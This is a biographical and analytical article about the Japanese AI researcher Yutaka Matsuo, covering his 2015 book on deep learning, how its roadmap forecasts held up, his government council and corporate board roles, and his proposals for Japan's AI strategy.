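# Yutaka Matsuo's public views on AI and his book on whether AI surpasses humans

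## Who is Yutaka Matsuo, and how did he come to speak for AI in Japan?

Yutaka Matsuo, born in 1975, is a Japanese computer scientist and a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo. He studies artificial intelligence (AI), especially deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots and image recognition. Since 2023 he has chaired the Japanese government's main expert councils on AI. He has also explained AI to the Japanese public for more than a decade, above all in *Does Artificial Intelligence Surpass Humans? Beyond Deep Learning* (March 2015), hereafter "the 2015 book".

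### From web mining to deep learning

Matsuo graduated from the University of Tokyo in 1997 and received his doctorate there in 2002. According to *Yutaka Matsuo*, Panasonic's profile of him as a director, he then joined the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a large public research body. He went to Stanford as a visiting scholar in August 2005 and returned to the University of Tokyo as an associate professor in October 2007. He has been a full professor since April 2019.

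His early speciality was web mining, extracting facts and patterns from web pages and the links between them. In slides for foreign journalists, Matsuo (2016) wrote that he had served on the programme committee of the WWW conference, a leading international meeting on web research, from 2007 and had chaired its web mining track in 2014 and 2016. A year later, in *人工知能は人間を超えるか*, slides for a government panel that share his 2015 book's Japanese title, he gave his h-index as 31, meaning that 31 of his papers had at least 31 citations each. He described this as the top level for web and AI research.

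According to the same CV, Matsuo became editor-in-chief of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's journal in 2012, the youngest person to hold the post by a wide margin. He held it until 2014, then became chair of the society's ethics committee. So he had standing among researchers before he was well known to the public.

His two years as editor came just as the field was changing direction. The philosopher Takayuki Suzuki describes the change in *はじめに* ("Introduction"). Early AI programs relied on knowledge that people wrote into them. MYCIN, for instance, used doctors' knowledge of blood infections to identify the infection and suggest a drug. This approach worked for narrow problems but failed on wider ones, because nobody could write down all the common sense needed in the real world.

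In machine learning, programmers give the computer examples instead of rules, and it learns from them how to sort or predict new cases. Given enough photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels.

A neural network is one kind of model that can learn in this way. Its design is loosely based on the brain. Layers of simple units pass signals forward, turning a pattern in the first layer, such as the pixels of a picture, into a pattern in the last layer, which is the answer. Training changes the strength of the connections between units. Researchers built such networks in the 1980s, but computers at the time could run only small ones.

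Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks that learn from data which aspects of the input matter. Suzuki dates its rise to around 2010, when computers had become fast enough, the internet supplied plenty of training data, and researchers had found better ways to train large networks. In 2012 a deep learning system won an image-recognition contest by a very large margin. People in Japan refer to what followed as the third AI boom. The first began with a conference at Dartmouth in 1956, and the second ran through the 1970s and 1980s.

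### The 2015 book and the mood around it

The third boom also brought alarm. In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published a warning about AI in *The Independent*. In *Countering singularity sensationalism*, a review of three books for *Nature*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2015) wrote of a "collective fear" of a coming singularity.

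The technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves itself, or builds better AI, so fast that the future becomes unpredictable. Popular writers often use the word more loosely, to mean the day when machines overtake people. The date most often given is 2045, which comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, an engineering director at Google. The bookseller Popular used both the date and the looser meaning in its blurb for the Chinese translation of the 2015 book, saying that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2045. It also advised readers to understand the machines before worrying about their jobs.

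The more immediate worry was jobs. In *The Economics of AI*, the Keio University economist Kotaro Tsuru (2021) recalled that pessimism about AI and employment spread rapidly in the mid-2010s. He thought people vaguely pictured AI as a robot with almost human intelligence, and so mostly feared the unknown. This is one economist's recollection, but a Japanese magazine from the time supports it. In the year's first issue of *Sangyo Noritsu* (2016), a reviewer of Matsuo's book mentioned well-known scholars and businesspeople who were warning that AI would destroy humanity, and observed that non-specialists could hardly see what was going on. The reviewer thought Matsuo had written the book to correct both lopsided ideas about AI and excessive hopes for it, in language that needed no prior knowledge.

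Kadokawa published Matsuo's *人工知能は人間を超えるか* in March 2015, at 263 pages and a price of 1,400 yen. The sales copy in the National Diet Library's entry for the e-book raises the possibility that AI may surpass humans and the question of when that day will come. The copy for a 2016 audio edition is darker still, with a question about whether the technology will take people's jobs and humanity's worth. The book itself gives a history of AI research and an explanation of deep learning.

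The book won the Okawa Publishing Award for 2015 and a judges' prize in the 2016 Business Book Awards, according to Matsuo's 2017 CV. Matsuo Lab, his research group at the university, reported that the book also won the grand prize for business books at the IT Engineers' Book Awards. The Chinese edition followed, with a blurb updated to mention the March 2016 victory of Google's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol.

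CiNii, a catalogue of Japanese academic libraries, lists Matsuo's 2015 book at 604 of them, which is wide distribution for a general introduction. Neither CiNii nor the National Diet Library gives a sales figure, so calling it a bestseller would be a guess. Scholars were still using the book years later, when Suzuki put it first among the overviews of AI research he recommended to his readers.

### Other books and broadcasts

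Matsuo had written for a general audience before the 2015 book. In 2014 he and Makoto Shiono published a book presented in its title as lessons from a University of Tokyo associate professor on the surprising things AI can do. Kadokawa published a revised edition in July 2016 under a new title, *人工知能はなぜ未来を変えるのか* ("Why AI Will Change the Future").

Matsuo also appeared on television at about the same time. Matsuo Lab's news list includes an episode on deep learning of *Science ZERO*, a science programme from the public broadcaster NHK, and an appearance on NHK's international news programme. His group also collaborated on DeepZenGo, a Go program that played a match against a Japanese honorary champion.

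A children's version, a large-format illustrated hardback based on the 2015 book, followed on 13 December 2017. Matsuo describes himself as its editorial supervisor. It is more technical than most children's books, with pages on the types of neural network that handle images and sequences. Matsuo was sitting on several government ministries' committees by the time he wrote a later note on his *Yoku Wakaru Jinko Chino* (2017), in which he complained that the media and those ministries sometimes discussed AI imprecisely because they did not understand the technical details.

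Nishiyama, Matsuo and Kobayashi's *Soutaika suru Chisei* (2020) ("The Relativization of Knowledge") is a 360-page book on how AI changes our picture of the world. Matsuo wrote the first part, on AI. Keita Nishiyama, an official from the economy ministry, wrote the second and longest, and the economist Keiichiro Kobayashi wrote the third. Matsuo warned that the book "is certainly not an easy read". He has also continued to write for newspapers. Matsuo Lab's *Book Review "Singularity is Closer" by Ray Kurzweil* announced his review of Kurzweil's later singularity book for the *Nikkei*, Japan's main business daily.

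### From ministry panels to the chair

Ministries were asking for Matsuo's advice before his book had won any awards. His *人工知能の未来* ("The Future of AI"), slides for a communications ministry panel, lists the book as recent work, along with committee seats at the economy and communications ministries. His 2017 CV adds the labour ministry, the Cabinet Office and the Financial Services Agency. The book probably helped, but officials would have looked for AI researchers during the boom anyway, and Matsuo was an obvious choice as a former editor of the AI society's journal.

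In 2017 he became chair of the Japan Deep Learning Association, which promotes the use of deep learning in industry. His larger government role came with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The best-known generative systems are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of writing to predict the next piece of text and which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. JST's *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023) reported that after ChatGPT's arrival the government reorganised an existing body into the AI Strategy Council and made Matsuo its chair. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida came to the first meeting and told ministries to move quickly on both the benefits and the risks. Japan was then behind other countries in developing, using and regulating generative AI.

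In July 2024 the council set up the AI Institutional Study Group to work on law and institutions, again with Matsuo as chair. Under the Cabinet Office's founding paper, *「ＡＩ制度研究会」の設置について（案）* (2024), meetings are closed as a rule, and the chair publishes the minutes but may withhold some or all of what the members discussed. One of the members was the executive director of the Japan Deep Learning Association, which Matsuo also chairs.

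The arrangement changed again in 2025, when parliament passed Japan's first AI law. The law created an AI Strategy Headquarters headed by the prime minister, with every minister as a member, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). The law came fully into force on 1 September. A new expert panel on AI strategy first met less than three weeks later, and the Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要* (2025), list Matsuo as chair. He had also chaired the older AI Strategy Council's fourteenth meeting that June.

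This makes it slightly hard to say which posts he still holds. His official profile, Matsuo Lab's *Yutaka Matsuo*, still listed the two older chairs in August 2026 with no end date, although the new panel now does the work.

| Body | Role | Since | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Deep Learning Association | Chair | 2017 | On his profile in August |
| AI Strategy Council | Chair | 2023 | On his profile, but the expert panel now advises the government |
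| AI Institutional Study Group | Chair | 2024 | On his profile with no end date |
| Tokyo AI Strategy Council (city government) | Chair | 2024 | On his profile in August |
| Expert panel on AI strategy | Chair | 2025 | Chaired its sixth meeting on 26 June |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Member | 2026 | On his profile in August |

He also sits on national councils for economic growth and, since 2026, for national security. The UN appointment is his first major international post of this kind. Matsuo Lab announced it on its news list on 18 February 2026. A Japanese translation of the panel's preliminary report was out by 20 August.

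At its June 2026 meeting, the expert panel considered a revised national plan for AI and a strategy for AI in particular industries. According to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回）議事概要* (2026), the members left the final handling of both documents to Matsuo as chair. Japanese councils often close their business this way, and ministries do most of the drafting, so it would be wrong to treat either document as his personal opinion, even though he had the last look at both.

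### Business ties

Matsuo has been an outside director of SoftBank Group, the technology investment company, since 2019. SoftBank Group's *Personnel Change and Formation of Board Directors, Audit & Supervisory Board Members* (2026) confirms him on the nine-member board from 24 June 2026 as an "independent officer", a stock exchange category for outside directors who are unlikely to have conflicts of interest with ordinary shareholders. The category does not cover whether a director is independent when advising a government.

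Panasonic Holdings, the electronics group, elected him an outside director on 23 June 2025. Panasonic's *Corporate Governance Activities of the Board of Directors* lists his attendance as 12 out of 12 board meetings, and Panasonic (2026) includes him in the board planned from June 2026. Nishiyama, his co-author from 2020, is also an outside director there. Since 2020 Matsuo has also been a technical adviser to Matsuo Institute Inc.

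These ties matter because Matsuo's public work overlaps with the companies' business. The panels he chairs advise on how Japan should invest in AI and what rules it should set, and SoftBank has staked its future on the technology. On the day the new board took office, SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders that he would spend his seventies pursuing "artificial superintelligence", or AI that surpasses human intelligence. According to Jiji Press' *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* (2026), he also wants to raise the company's net asset value fourteenfold, to 1,000 trillion yen, within 16 years, chiefly through AI.

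None of this is evidence that a board seat has changed Matsuo's advice, and he was making the case for deep learning years before he joined either board. Other members of the expert panel also have company ties, including Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Ren Ito, a co-founder of the AI company Sakana AI. But the Cabinet Office lists Kitano and Ito under their companies and Matsuo only under his university. His directorships appear on his laboratory's profile but not in the minutes.

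## What does the 2015 book argue, and how have its forecasts fared?

In the 2015 book, Matsuo argues that AI had disappointed people for half a century for one reason, which deep learning had begun to remove. According to the *Sangyo Noritsu* reviewer, his forecasts for work and daily life are in chapter 6, after the history and the explanation of deep learning. He made the same case in talks between June 2015 and December 2016. The worked examples, error rates and dated charts described below come from those talks.

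### One obstacle behind three booms

In June 2015, Matsuo told an audience at RIETI, a government economics institute, that each AI boom gave machines one new ability. In the first boom it was search, in which a program tries one possible step after another until it reaches the goal. Search is enough for a maze or a simple puzzle, but somebody has to describe the problem in a form the program can search, and nobody could do that for most real problems.

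In the second AI boom, researchers gave programs knowledge. MYCIN, the medical program, had about 500 rules. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense, was still unfinished 20 years later. Even the phrase "part of" was hard to define. Taro Yamada's thumb is part of him, and he is part of a board of directors, but his thumb is not part of the board.

In the third boom, programs learned from data, but people still did the hardest part, which was choosing the features. Features are the measurable aspects of the data that a program uses to tell cases apart. In one of Matsuo's examples, a program has to predict people's incomes from their sex, region, height and favourite colour. It will do badly until somebody thinks of adding age and occupation.

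This human work is called feature engineering. Matsuo thought that two older puzzles came from the same weakness.

One was the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to consider only the relevant consequences of an action. Matsuo retold the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story of robots that must fetch a battery from a room, where it sits on a wagon with a bomb. The first robot pulls out the wagon with the bomb still on it and blows up. The second tries to work out every side effect of its actions, and is still considering the colour of the walls and the turning of the wheels when the bomb explodes. The last is told to ignore whatever is irrelevant, but it never enters the room because it is still listing the thousands of things to ignore.

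The other was symbol grounding, the problem of connecting a word to the thing it stands for. Someone who knows what horses and stripes look like will recognise a zebra at first sight after hearing that it is a horse with stripes. A computer given the same sentence can't do this, because it has only the words and nothing connecting them to actual horses or stripes.

Matsuo's diagnosis was that computers could not extract features from raw data, so they had no concepts of their own for describing what happens when a robot moves, and no concept of a horse or a stripe to attach a name to. In a 2016 University of Tokyo lecture, he called this dependence on humans to do the modelling AI's only problem and its greatest.

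The diagnosis fits the zebra example better than the bomb example, because a robot with perfect eyesight would recognise the bomb but would still have to decide which consequences to think about. Matsuo may have thought so too. His June 2015 chart of future research includes a solution to the frame problem, while the 2016 versions have only planning and inference.

### Why deep learning seemed to remove it

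In *Deep Learning と人工知能の発展*, a 2015 conference paper, Matsuo wrote that deep learning's main contribution was a workable way to obtain representations "automatically without human intervention". He added that the technology was not yet mature.

His June 2015 talk explains the method through the autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input, such as a picture. Matsuo illustrated how pointless this sounds with a borrowed comparison to handing a shopkeeper a 10,000-yen note and getting one back. The picture has to pass through a middle layer that holds a compressed version of it, and to rebuild the picture from that version, the network must find the patterns that matter, called features. Researchers then train another layer on those features, and repeat the process for each higher layer.

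Others had tried similar ideas since 1980. Matsuo argued that these attempts failed because the lower-level features weren't robust enough to build on. Once researchers had enough computing power, they made the features more robust by adding noise and cutting connections during training.

Google's 2012 "cat" experiment showed what this could produce. In *Will AI surpass human intelligence?*, his July 2016 slides for foreign journalists, Matsuo describes how researchers fed a large network images from YouTube. Although nobody had defined a cat for the network, units in its lower layers came to respond to simple shapes, and units in its higher layers to more complex ones, such as human faces and cats.

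The same slides give results from ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that deep learning won in 2012. The 2011 winner had an error rate of 25.7%. In 2012, the deep learning team's program had an error rate of 16.4%, and the best rival program, which used hand-made features, had 26.6%. The winning rate fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. In February 2015, a month before the book appeared, Microsoft researchers reported 4.9%, compared with 5.1% for a human.

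That human was one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, so "better than humans" meant better than him at one labelling task. The drop in 2012 is stronger evidence for Matsuo's argument, because the rival teams had spent years improving their features and had made only small gains.

Matsuo then returned to the question in his title. He argued that the brain works by electrical signals and chemical changes, so thinking is information processing, and a computer should be able to do it. AI's founders believed this in 1956. Researchers later discovered what had stood in the way, and because they were now overcoming that obstacle, Matsuo thought they should return to the founders' belief. His conclusion follows only if features were the sole obstacle.

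### The route to 2030

Deep learning also helped machines improve by practice. In reinforcement learning, a program repeats actions that earned it a reward. DeepMind, later bought by Google, gave such a program only the screen image and score of old Atari games. The program beat the best human scores in about half of the games. In May 2015, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley learned to assemble a toy plane by trial and error. Matsuo expected machines to develop roughly as a baby does, with recognition first, then movement, then language.

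His charts divide this into six stages on a time axis that ends at 2030, with marks at 2014, 2020 and 2025. He places robots around 2020 and language in the second half of the decade.

| Stage | What the machine learns | Uses in Matsuo's 2016 chart | Record by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Images | Features of pictures | Advertising, diagnosis from scans | As forecast |
| 2. Several kinds of data | Features of video and sensor data combined | Security, monitoring | Largely as forecast |
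| 3. Robotics | How its own actions relate to what it senses | Driverless cars, farming, distribution | Partial |
| 4. Interaction | Features of things, found by acting on them | Housework, nursing care | Mostly demonstrations |
| 5. Symbol grounding | Links between words and those features | Translation, cross-border shopping | Early, by another route |
| 6. Knowledge from language | Further abstraction from grounded text | Education, secretarial and office work | Early, by another route |

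The order mattered because each stage was to supply features for the next. A machine would learn what an apple is by seeing and handling apples, and the word would then have meaning for it. In a November 2016 lecture to a business audience, Matsuo gave the simplified definition that a machine understands a sentence if it can turn the sentence into a picture or film and do the reverse. He expected real automatic translation based on such understanding in 10 to 15 years.

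In his 2016 talks, Matsuo also began to distinguish "child AI" from "adult AI". Adult AI does expert work, such as medical diagnosis, using features and knowledge that people have built into it. He put IBM's quiz-winning program Watson in this group, along with the driverless cars of the day, which needed very precise maps. Child AI learns its own features and does what small children can do, such as recognising an object and picking it up.

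The names "adult AI" and "child AI" come from Moravec's paradox, the observation from the 1980s that computers find a child's skills harder than an expert's. Matsuo thought deep learning was overturning it. He expected adult AI to spread in medicine, finance and education, and child AI in farming, construction and food processing, where he saw an opportunity for Japan.

### The roadmap in late 2026

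The early stages went much as he expected. Error rates on ImageNet had fallen to 3.1% by his November 2016 lecture, and large models now take in several kinds of data at once. In *生成AIから実世界応用へ*, the Waseda University roboticist Ogata (2024) gave the example of Google's Gemini, which combines video, speech and language.

After that, developments stopped following the book's order because AI gained language abilities earlier than forecast. Scores on GLUE, a set of language tests, rose by about 25% in two years from 2018 and passed the human score of 87.1, according to Matsuo's 2021 talk to engineers. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. In a public lecture in July, *AIはどのように考えて話すのか?*, Okazaki (2026) describes AI that writes programs in place of people and solves hard mathematical problems. Matsuo's forecast had placed this kind of work closest to 2030. The models learned it mostly from text,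 without first learning to handle objects.

Robots have progressed more slowly. In August 2025 Ogata's group ran humanoid robots at the Osaka Expo for two weeks. They took out laundry, helped people put on socks, and folded T-shirts, trousers and other clothes 4,300 times. These tasks fit the housework and care in Matsuo's stage four, and the robots learned them from data, as he had predicted. But they were selected tasks at an exhibition, which is far from running a household.

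In May 2025, *MIT Technology Review Japan* was still asking when household robots would become intelligent, and it ran a headline saying that a shortage of data was holding back the revolution. This evidence is older than the evidence on language, so it may understate what robots can do now. Driverless taxis, which are part of stage three, already carry passengers in some cities.

The shortage of robot data probably explains most of the reversal. In a 2016 lecture, the neuroscientist Mitsuo Kawato said that a Go program can learn from tens of millions of games, but nobody can make a robot fall over tens of millions of times, because it would break. Text was already on the internet in enormous quantities. The largest open collection of robot data, released in October 2023, held about a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot, and Ogata questioned whether simply gathering more would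 solve the problem.

Language models now help robots as well. Ogata's group has used one to plan a real robot's actions, to test whether the robot could complete a long task. Matsuo had expected the reverse, that action would help with language.

Language models have also blurred Matsuo's distinction between child AI and adult AI. They learn their own features, which makes them child AI by his definition, but they do the office and expert work he assigned to adult AI.

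Matsuo was right to bet on deep learning. In June 2015 he called it a general technology that could potentially replace all white-collar work. In November 2016, when Watson and SoftBank's Pepper robot were in the news, he told his business audience that expectations of AI in general were too high and that deep learning was the only part worth investing in. His detailed forecast for jobs was more cautious. He expected people to keep doing creative work and making decisions based on data analysis for the next 5 to 15 years, but generative AI was doing a good deal of both within eight years.

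### How Matsuo changed his account

Matsuo still held to the order of stages in 2020. His part of *Soutaika suru Chisei* appeared that March, and he presented it at RIETI in December. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3, the large language model from which ChatGPT later came. One of his slides was still headed "current natural language processing is not the real thing". He explained that a program processing a sentence about a big apple tree does not know what an apple or a tree is, but knows that "apple" often appears near "fruit".

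He was puzzled that programs that understood so little could nearly match humans, and he concluded that a program with real understanding should beat humans.

Matsuo thought the missing part was a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what a machine will sense next from what it senses and does now. He described intelligence as a two-floor building, with an "animal OS" downstairs that perceives and moves and a "language app" upstairs that handles words and numbers. In people, each floor can drive the other, so a sentence can call up an imagined scene. Machine translation already matched or beat human translators with the language app alone, but he thought it would be complete only when the two floors were properly connected.

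The rest of his part is more speculative. Matsuo argues that humans can understand only systems that a few parameters can describe, while deep learning can model systems with hundreds of millions. On this view, human intelligence is a small part of the range of possible intelligences, shaped by the need to survive and by life in three dimensions.

His tone changed over the next two years. In the 2021 talk he listed legal work, personnel, procurement and negotiation among the tasks that GPT-3 might make possible. He was still cautious in April 2022, when Matsuo Lab's slides for a Cabinet Office meeting described AI as poor at tasks that contain other tasks, such as driving, or conversation that involves carrying out work.

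After ChatGPT's release, Matsuo (2023) wrote in *AIの進化と日本の戦略*, a set of slides from February, that a model which only predicts the next word has learned to manipulate mathematical concepts by predicting mathematical texts. He said it has also learned something like a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and feel, by predicting dialogue in novels. He expected effects on almost all white-collar work, probably noticeable within two or three years. A month later Matsuo (2023) told a government council that ChatGPT could grasp the context of a question and answer it accurately.

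This is a large change from 2020, but he does not admit in his slides from 2020, 2021, February 2023 or March 2025 that the roadmap had the order wrong. He comes closest in the February 2023 slides, where he remarks that even researchers were surprised at how much GPT-3 had learned.

The book's argument about features has held up better than its roadmap, and Matsuo's group still uses it. Matsuo Lab (2024) defines deep learning as machine learning in which the machine sets the features itself. In 2015, Matsuo did not foresee that text alone would be rich enough to learn useful features from.

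### Do the machines understand anything?

Noriko Arai, a researcher at the National Institute of Informatics, rejected the premise from the start. She was running a project to build a program that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance examination. In NIRA's *The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a think-tank collection to which Matsuo also contributed, she compared deep learning to principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many variables into a few. She argued that such a method would never lead to an understanding of meaning or to rational judgment beyond human capabilities. Even so, she thought AI at the level of her program, which scored about average among human candidates, could replace around 30% of white-collar staff.

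Matsuo would hardly dispute the word "statistics", since in his 2020 talk he summed up deep learning as least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, with deep functions in place of the line. He and Arai disagreed about what such fitting can achieve, and on ability the evidence has supported him. In a March 2025 talk to engineers, he showed the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 solving mathematics problems from the examination that Arai's program was built to pass. Arai's prediction about office work has held up better than the limit she set on machine judgment.

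Toru Nishigaki, a scholar of informatics, criticised the interpretation of the cat experiment that Matsuo relied on. According to Yamamoto's summary in *&lt;Book Review&gt; Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, Nishigaki argued in his 2018 book that Google's network sorted images by their patterns, and its groups happened to match a human category. But a concept can depend on more than appearance. For example, Japanese supermarkets sell the same fish as *hamachi* when it is farmed and *buri* when it is wild.

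The review does not mention Matsuo, but its point is an objection to his early stages, since a machine could not learn where fish grew up from any number of photographs of them. It is a weaker objection to language models, which can learn that distinction from how people write about fish.

Machines now meet the definition Matsuo gave in 2016. Okazaki's lecture includes a picture of a cat and other animals playing, which ChatGPT drew on request in the style of a medieval Japanese scroll. Current models can also describe pictures.

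Other Japanese researchers want more than that. Yasuo Kuniyoshi wrote in *真に人間のためになる次世代AIへ* (2024) that GPT does not really know what "meaning" is. In 2015, Matsuo had named him among the roboticists tackling symbol grounding through the body. Kurohashi is more positive in *AIの歴史と未来* (2025), published by Arai's institute, and credits systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini with the beginnings of "real" cleverness.

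Models can already do a great deal of intellectual work without a body, but more capable ones will not settle this disagreement, because the two sides mean different things by "understanding". In his March 2025 talk, a few weeks after his *Nikkei* review of Kurzweil, Matsuo applied the question to people. He suggested that if people come to rely on medicines that AI designed in ways no human can follow, they will have to ask what it means for a person to understand something.

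## What does he say Japan must do to compete in AI?

In 2015, Matsuo thought Japan could win the race to develop AI. In his essay for NIRA that October, he called AI a potential "trump card" for raising productivity and reviving industry. Japan's birth rate was falling and its population was ageing, so he thought it needed AI more than a country with plenty of workers did. He compared the moment with 1995, when the internet was new and its dominant companies had yet to emerge.

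He was confident partly because Japan's AI research society had about 3,000 members, compared with 5,000 in the international one. He also thought language would be no barrier, because AI rests on algorithms. He thought Japan could catch up in about two years if it also trained a new generation of engineers in deep learning.

Membership was a poor measure of strength in deep learning because the field was still new to most AI researchers. The engineers did not arrive in large numbers either. Matsuo's basic course in deep learning had 28 students in 2015 and 116 in 2017.

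### Machines for work that varies

In his July 2016 slides for foreign journalists, Matsuo proposed that Japan combine child AI, which learns its own features, with the machinery that Japanese companies already made well. A factory robot can repeat one movement because every part it handles is the same. Plants, soil and food differ in size, colour and shape, so a machine has to recognise what is in front of it before it can act.

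Matsuo expected automation to come in steps. In construction, machines would first measure the site, then learn earthwork and interior work, and eventually carry out whole projects. In food processing, they would start with sorting, then move to cutting and preparing meat. He thought image recognition alone would cut the cost of monitoring work by more than 99%. Japan was short of workers for farming, logistics, elderly care and dismantling nuclear reactors, so companies there had a strong reason to buy such machines.

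He compared the competition to a football tournament. One group of companies started from information tasks, such as email, schedules and answering questions, where convenience matters most. His slide had the initials G, F, M, A and A, presumably for Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. The other group started from physical tasks, such as moving and processing things, where reliability matters most. He expected the winners of the two groups to meet in a knockout stage, competing to supply AI and robots for homes and businesses. In his view, Japan's best chance was to win the physical group first.

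This was a sensible way to avoid competing with Google at its own business. But it depended on the two groups staying separate for some time, and language models now help robots plan their actions. A company that wins at information tasks can therefore use some of its technology when it turns to machines.

### From winning to following

By April 2022, Matsuo no longer talked about winning outright. In *IT・AIの進化と地方再生* ("The Evolution of IT and AI and Regional Revival"), his slides for a Cabinet Office meeting, he wrote that he had been recommending deep learning since 2014 but the state had never focused enough of its research on it. He thought the US government had done no better, but American companies had made up for it with their own money. Apple alone had announced that it would invest about 46 trillion yen in AI and other areas over five years. He also put Microsoft's planned investment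 in OpenAI at 11 trillion yen, about a hundred times the $1 billion that Microsoft had announced in 2019. Japan was far behind whichever figure is used.

He recommended a "follower strategy", in which Japan would keep up with the leaders and look for chances to win along the way. He told officials not to write plans in the style of the Imperial General Headquarters, whose wartime bulletins announced victories while Japan was losing.

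Machinery was still at the centre of his plan. He divided products into four levels of difficulty:

1. Recognition alone, using an ordinary camera.
2. Recognition added to existing hardware, such as a standard robot.
3. Hardware redesigned around AI. A fully self-driving car, for example, might not look like today's cars.
4. New infrastructure as well, such as delivery routes built only for goods.

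Matsuo wanted Japan to compete in the harder areas of AI, where manufacturing skill mattered more and there were fewer rivals. American start-ups were good at the easier areas, where they could release software quickly.

Two years later he was blunter. At a round table on 4 April 2024, which the Japan Economic Foundation published as *Is AI a Friend or Foe of Humans?* (2024), he said that Japan was "completely behind" in digital technology, noting that Zoom, Word and the Mac were all American. Because AI was a new digital technology, he said, Japan was starting from a position where it could not compete.

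Matsuo still thought Japan was doing well in generative AI. Although it had not narrowed the gap, it had not fallen much further behind, and it was adding computing power and had a good number of developers. In the Japanese transcript, but not the English version, he compares the situation to shogi, or Japanese chess. A losing player normally has no clear path to victory because the leader uses their advantage to gain more. The loser can only keep making the best available moves and wait for a chance. Matsuo suggested that a change of administration in the United States might bring one, but did not explain how.

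This is reasonable advice for a weaker player, but it is hard to test because almost any sensible policy can count as a "best move". Matsuo also chaired the council that had advised on many of those policies. A month later, in *生成AIの産業における可能性* ("The Potential of Generative AI in Industry"), he gave that council a timeline of Japan's generative AI policy. The timeline included the economy ministry's GENIAC project, which began in February 2024 to strengthen generative AI development in Japan.

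Chizuru Suga, an economy ministry official at the round table, thought people were too hard on Japan. In her view, every country except the United States and China was behind, and Japan looked like a failure in digital technology partly because it did so well in other industries.

### His response to generative AI

Generative AI reached office work first, an area Matsuo had expected American companies to dominate. He gave his February 2023 forecast for white-collar jobs to a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. That April, the team put it near the front of its *AI White Paper* summary (2023) as part of its case for a new national strategy. The proposed strategy covered domestic AI development, use by government and business, and a new approach to regulation.

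Chatbots also made language matter more than Matsuo had expected in 2015. At the round table, Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, said most Japanese users had difficulty accepting tools in English, which kept them from the most advanced ones, though automatic translation had already lowered the barrier for young people. She also thought Japanese developers had an advantage because they have to think about more than one language from the start.

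In his March 2025 talk to engineers, Matsuo said the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released an open model that matched OpenAI's o1. He said its app gained more than 100 million users in seven days, while companies including Toyota and SoftBank banned it at work for fear of data leaks. He drew no lesson for Japan, but DeepSeek's release gives some support to his follower strategy, because a country that is behind can build on a strong open model without paying to train its own from scratch.

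That April, he discussed support for start-ups with the communications ministry in *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* ("Latest AI Trends and the Development of the Ecosystem"). In August, his laboratory announced an interview with him in a notice titled *Nikkei Newspaper published an interview with Prof. Matsuo* (2025).

By 2026 he was again talking mainly about machines, now under the name "physical AI". In Panasonic's *Outside Director/UTokyo Professor × Group CTO* (2026), a May conversation, he described this as AI that senses real conditions, makes a judgment and changes how devices behave, and he expected it to become a major area of competition. He praised Panasonic's concern for quality and safety, which is unsurprising because he is one of its directors. But he also thought the company relied too much on intuition about what customers want, and he wanted it to use sales data and customer feedback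 earlier in design. A refrigerator maker, for example, should ask how families want to live before it improves the cooling again.

### Why companies hesitate

In 2016 Matsuo listed quick decisions by large organisations among Japan's advantages, because people of different generations there understood AI. By 2024 he had reversed his view of their decision-making. At the round table he said that innovation often fails in Japanese companies because the people in charge do not take responsibility.

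The first was a question he had heard around him, whether Singapore's copyright law applies if a company trains AI on cloud servers that are physically in Singapore. A lawyer will say it might. Matsuo thought there was almost no real risk, but once a lawyer has raised the possibility, the manager in charge finds it harder to go ahead.

His second example was a language model trained on personal data. Japanese law regulates the handling of personal information, and some may remain in a data set however carefully developers clean it. Legal experts can say only that the finished model might then also count as personal information, and Matsuo said that in the end nothing can be done.

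He proposed that the government create precedents. Legal experts could state publicly that a company may make a particular decision in a given kind of case, or point to how a national project had handled the same problem. A manager could then follow the precedent without taking personal responsibility for the decision.

This would be cheap and would suit cases where the law is unclear but the danger is small. It would work better for the question about personal data than for the one about Singapore, since a Japanese official cannot settle what Singapore's law means. Fear is not the only obstacle, either. The Thai newspaper *Krungthep Turakij* (2026) reported in August that only 8.4% of Japanese workers used AI in their jobs, and blamed old computer systems and a lack of digital skills as well as fear of mistakes.

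The government has since tried to change the law on data. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Japan risks becoming an 'AI colony', its digital minister warns* that the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, defended a bill in June that would loosen the rules on consent. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), the bill would let developers train AI on people's medical and criminal records without their consent. The lower house had passed it and the upper house was considering it, while opposition parties worried about leaks. Permission to train on such data would help developers, but it would not by itself answer Matsuo's question about the status of the finished model.

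### Engineers, start-ups and shared robot data

Matsuo has most consistently called for more young engineers. By February 2021 his laboratory had taught more than 6,000 students and working people, according to his 2022 slides. He was especially keen on Japan's technical colleges, which produce about 10,000 graduates a year, many only about 20. He reasoned that someone who already knows electronics and machinery can learn deep learning quickly, while a deep learning specialist needs a long time to learn hardware.

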